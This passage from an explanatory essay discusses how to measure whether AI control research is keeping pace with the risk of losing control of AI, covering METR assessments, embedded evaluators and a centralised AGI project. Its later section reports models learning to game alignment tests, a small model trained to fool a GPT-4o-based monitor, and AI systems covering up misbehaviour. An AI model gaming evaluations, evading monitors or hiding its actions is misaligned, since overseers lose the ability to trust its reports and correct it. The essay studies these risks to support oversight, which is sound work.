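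Forecasters could take some inputs from published judgements, but a single probability does not determine a distribution. In Patel's interview, Christiano gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. This implies a median of about 17 months if the log standard deviation is 0.8, and about 23 months if it is 1.5. To choose between these standard deviations, forecasters would need at least one more probability from him, such as the chance within five years.

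A single bell curve may also be the wrong shape. Cotra argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over months, because nobody knows whether recursive self-improvement will suddenly produce AI able to overpower humanity. Suppose the median time to loss of control is equally likely to be one year, because AI improves itself quickly, or ten years, because it does not. If the other inputs stay the same as in the starting case, control has a 5 per cent chance of being solved first with fast self-improvement and a 57 per cent chance without it. The average is 31 per cent, but it would be more useful to publish both figures and look for evidence about which case is true.

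### Proposals for tracking the risk

METR has published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk that frontier AI development leads to loss of control. It had been working towards this since at least 2025, when its *Progress Report* described a plan to assess regularly whether the whole frontier AI industry posed a significant near-term risk of this kind. METR planned to assess each company as a whole rather than one model at a time, then combine the results in a public report. It would use evidence from tests of the most advanced models, real-world effects, extrapolation and information from the companies. The pilot with four companies in early 2026 was a first attempt at such an assessment.

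Regular public assessments would help estimate the time to loss of control, but they would not measure the whole gap. Even if METR found that AI systems could not cause loss of control in the next six months, researchers might still need ten years to solve control and have only three. A report on the gap would also have to track progress on control and assess whether it was fast enough.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends giving independent evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. They would examine at least how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what the agents have permission to do, and how well aligned its models are. They would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. If the evaluators used the same measures each time, their reports could give outsiders part of what they need to see whether control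 is keeping up with capability.

The proposal closest to measuring the gap assumes that the US government has taken over AGI development. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether it should. Under the proposal, the project would continuously assess whether it was on track to align smarter-than-human AI before building it, so that its leaders could stop in time if it was not.

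Hastings-Woodhouse suggests some evidence for this test. If researchers struggle to prevent cheating, deception and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules), alignment is probably harder than they hoped. If their methods keep working as models get larger, it is probably easier. For example, a method that halves deception in both small and large models is more promising than one that halves it in small models but cuts it by only a tenth in large ones. The project would need to choose exact measures and decide which results count as being on track, because a falling rate of deception alone does not show that researchers will finish on time.

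Staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever effective compute had grown by a set amount or a model showed a listed capability. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, in 2025 OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests after a twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic's after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, these increases take about 3.6, 7.2 and 9.3 months. Quarterly reports would be more frequent than any of these tests, but the list of capabilities matters because a sudden advance could still happen between reports.

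A central project would have a board of technical experts with the legal power to stop it from training new models, and a team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Acting on a bad result would be easier for a central project than for a company, because the project would have no domestic rivals. But its leaders might still refuse to stop if they feared that China would continue.

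### How the measurement could go wrong

Outsiders may not see the evidence that matters most. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the assessment of its research speed had several plausible interpretations, so readers cannot check whether they would interpret it differently. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information, such as details about computing power and training, would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. These are reasonable grounds for some secrecy, but the share of computing power given to control is one of the figures outsiders most need.

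Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. The report she helped write on the Hugging Face attack explained its methods but did not include the prompts or code. She also argues that evaluators do not yet have much to verify, because companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and she would rather have evaluators produce new evidence. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, outside evaluators currently have to explain in advance why each piece of information they want to publish is closely connected to misalignment. That is hard to do for evidence whose importance becomes clear only in combination with other evidence.

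Companies may also grade their own work too generously. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic had also counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR expected the company to revise the report, so outside review did help, but the original gave inadequate support for a correct conclusion.

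Outside reviews can be biased too if the company can block them, because the published ones may be more favourable than the rest. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Such bias is less of a worry with METR's later reports, which Anthropic cannot veto.

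Developers want good scores, so any measure can also become a target. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether their training has just taught models to game the alignment tests. In one of METR's experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) learned to fool a monitor based on the much larger GPT-4o after training directly against it. The monitor's detection rate would have fallen as the model learned, and a developer looking only at that rate might have thought the model was becoming safer.

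Evaluators can reduce this problem by keeping some tests secret and replacing them often, but that takes a lot of work. *The situation we are in* quotes a statement from inside METR that it was struggling to build benchmarks fast enough. More money may help, and METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. AI systems may also interfere with the evidence. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up misbehaviour, and recommended protecting the tools that record their actions as carefully as other critical security systems.

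Even good measurements may arrive too late. Almost four months passed before METR reported that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. If progress was twice as fast as before, developers made as much progress in that time as they would previously have made in nearly eight months. Faster communication would help only a little. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that an emergency system created in 1959 cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, but the people using it still had to recognise an emergency.

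The moment the gap reaches zero would be even harder to recognise than a capability threshold. A government or company could instead decide in advance how low the chance of solving control first may fall before it slows down. With the example's log standard deviations and independent times, a 90 per cent chance requires the median time to loss of control to be more than five times the median time to solve control. If the median time to solve control were eight years, a 90 per cent minimum would require slowing down when the median time to loss of control was still about 41 years. By the time the two medians were equal, the chance would have fallen to 50 per cent.
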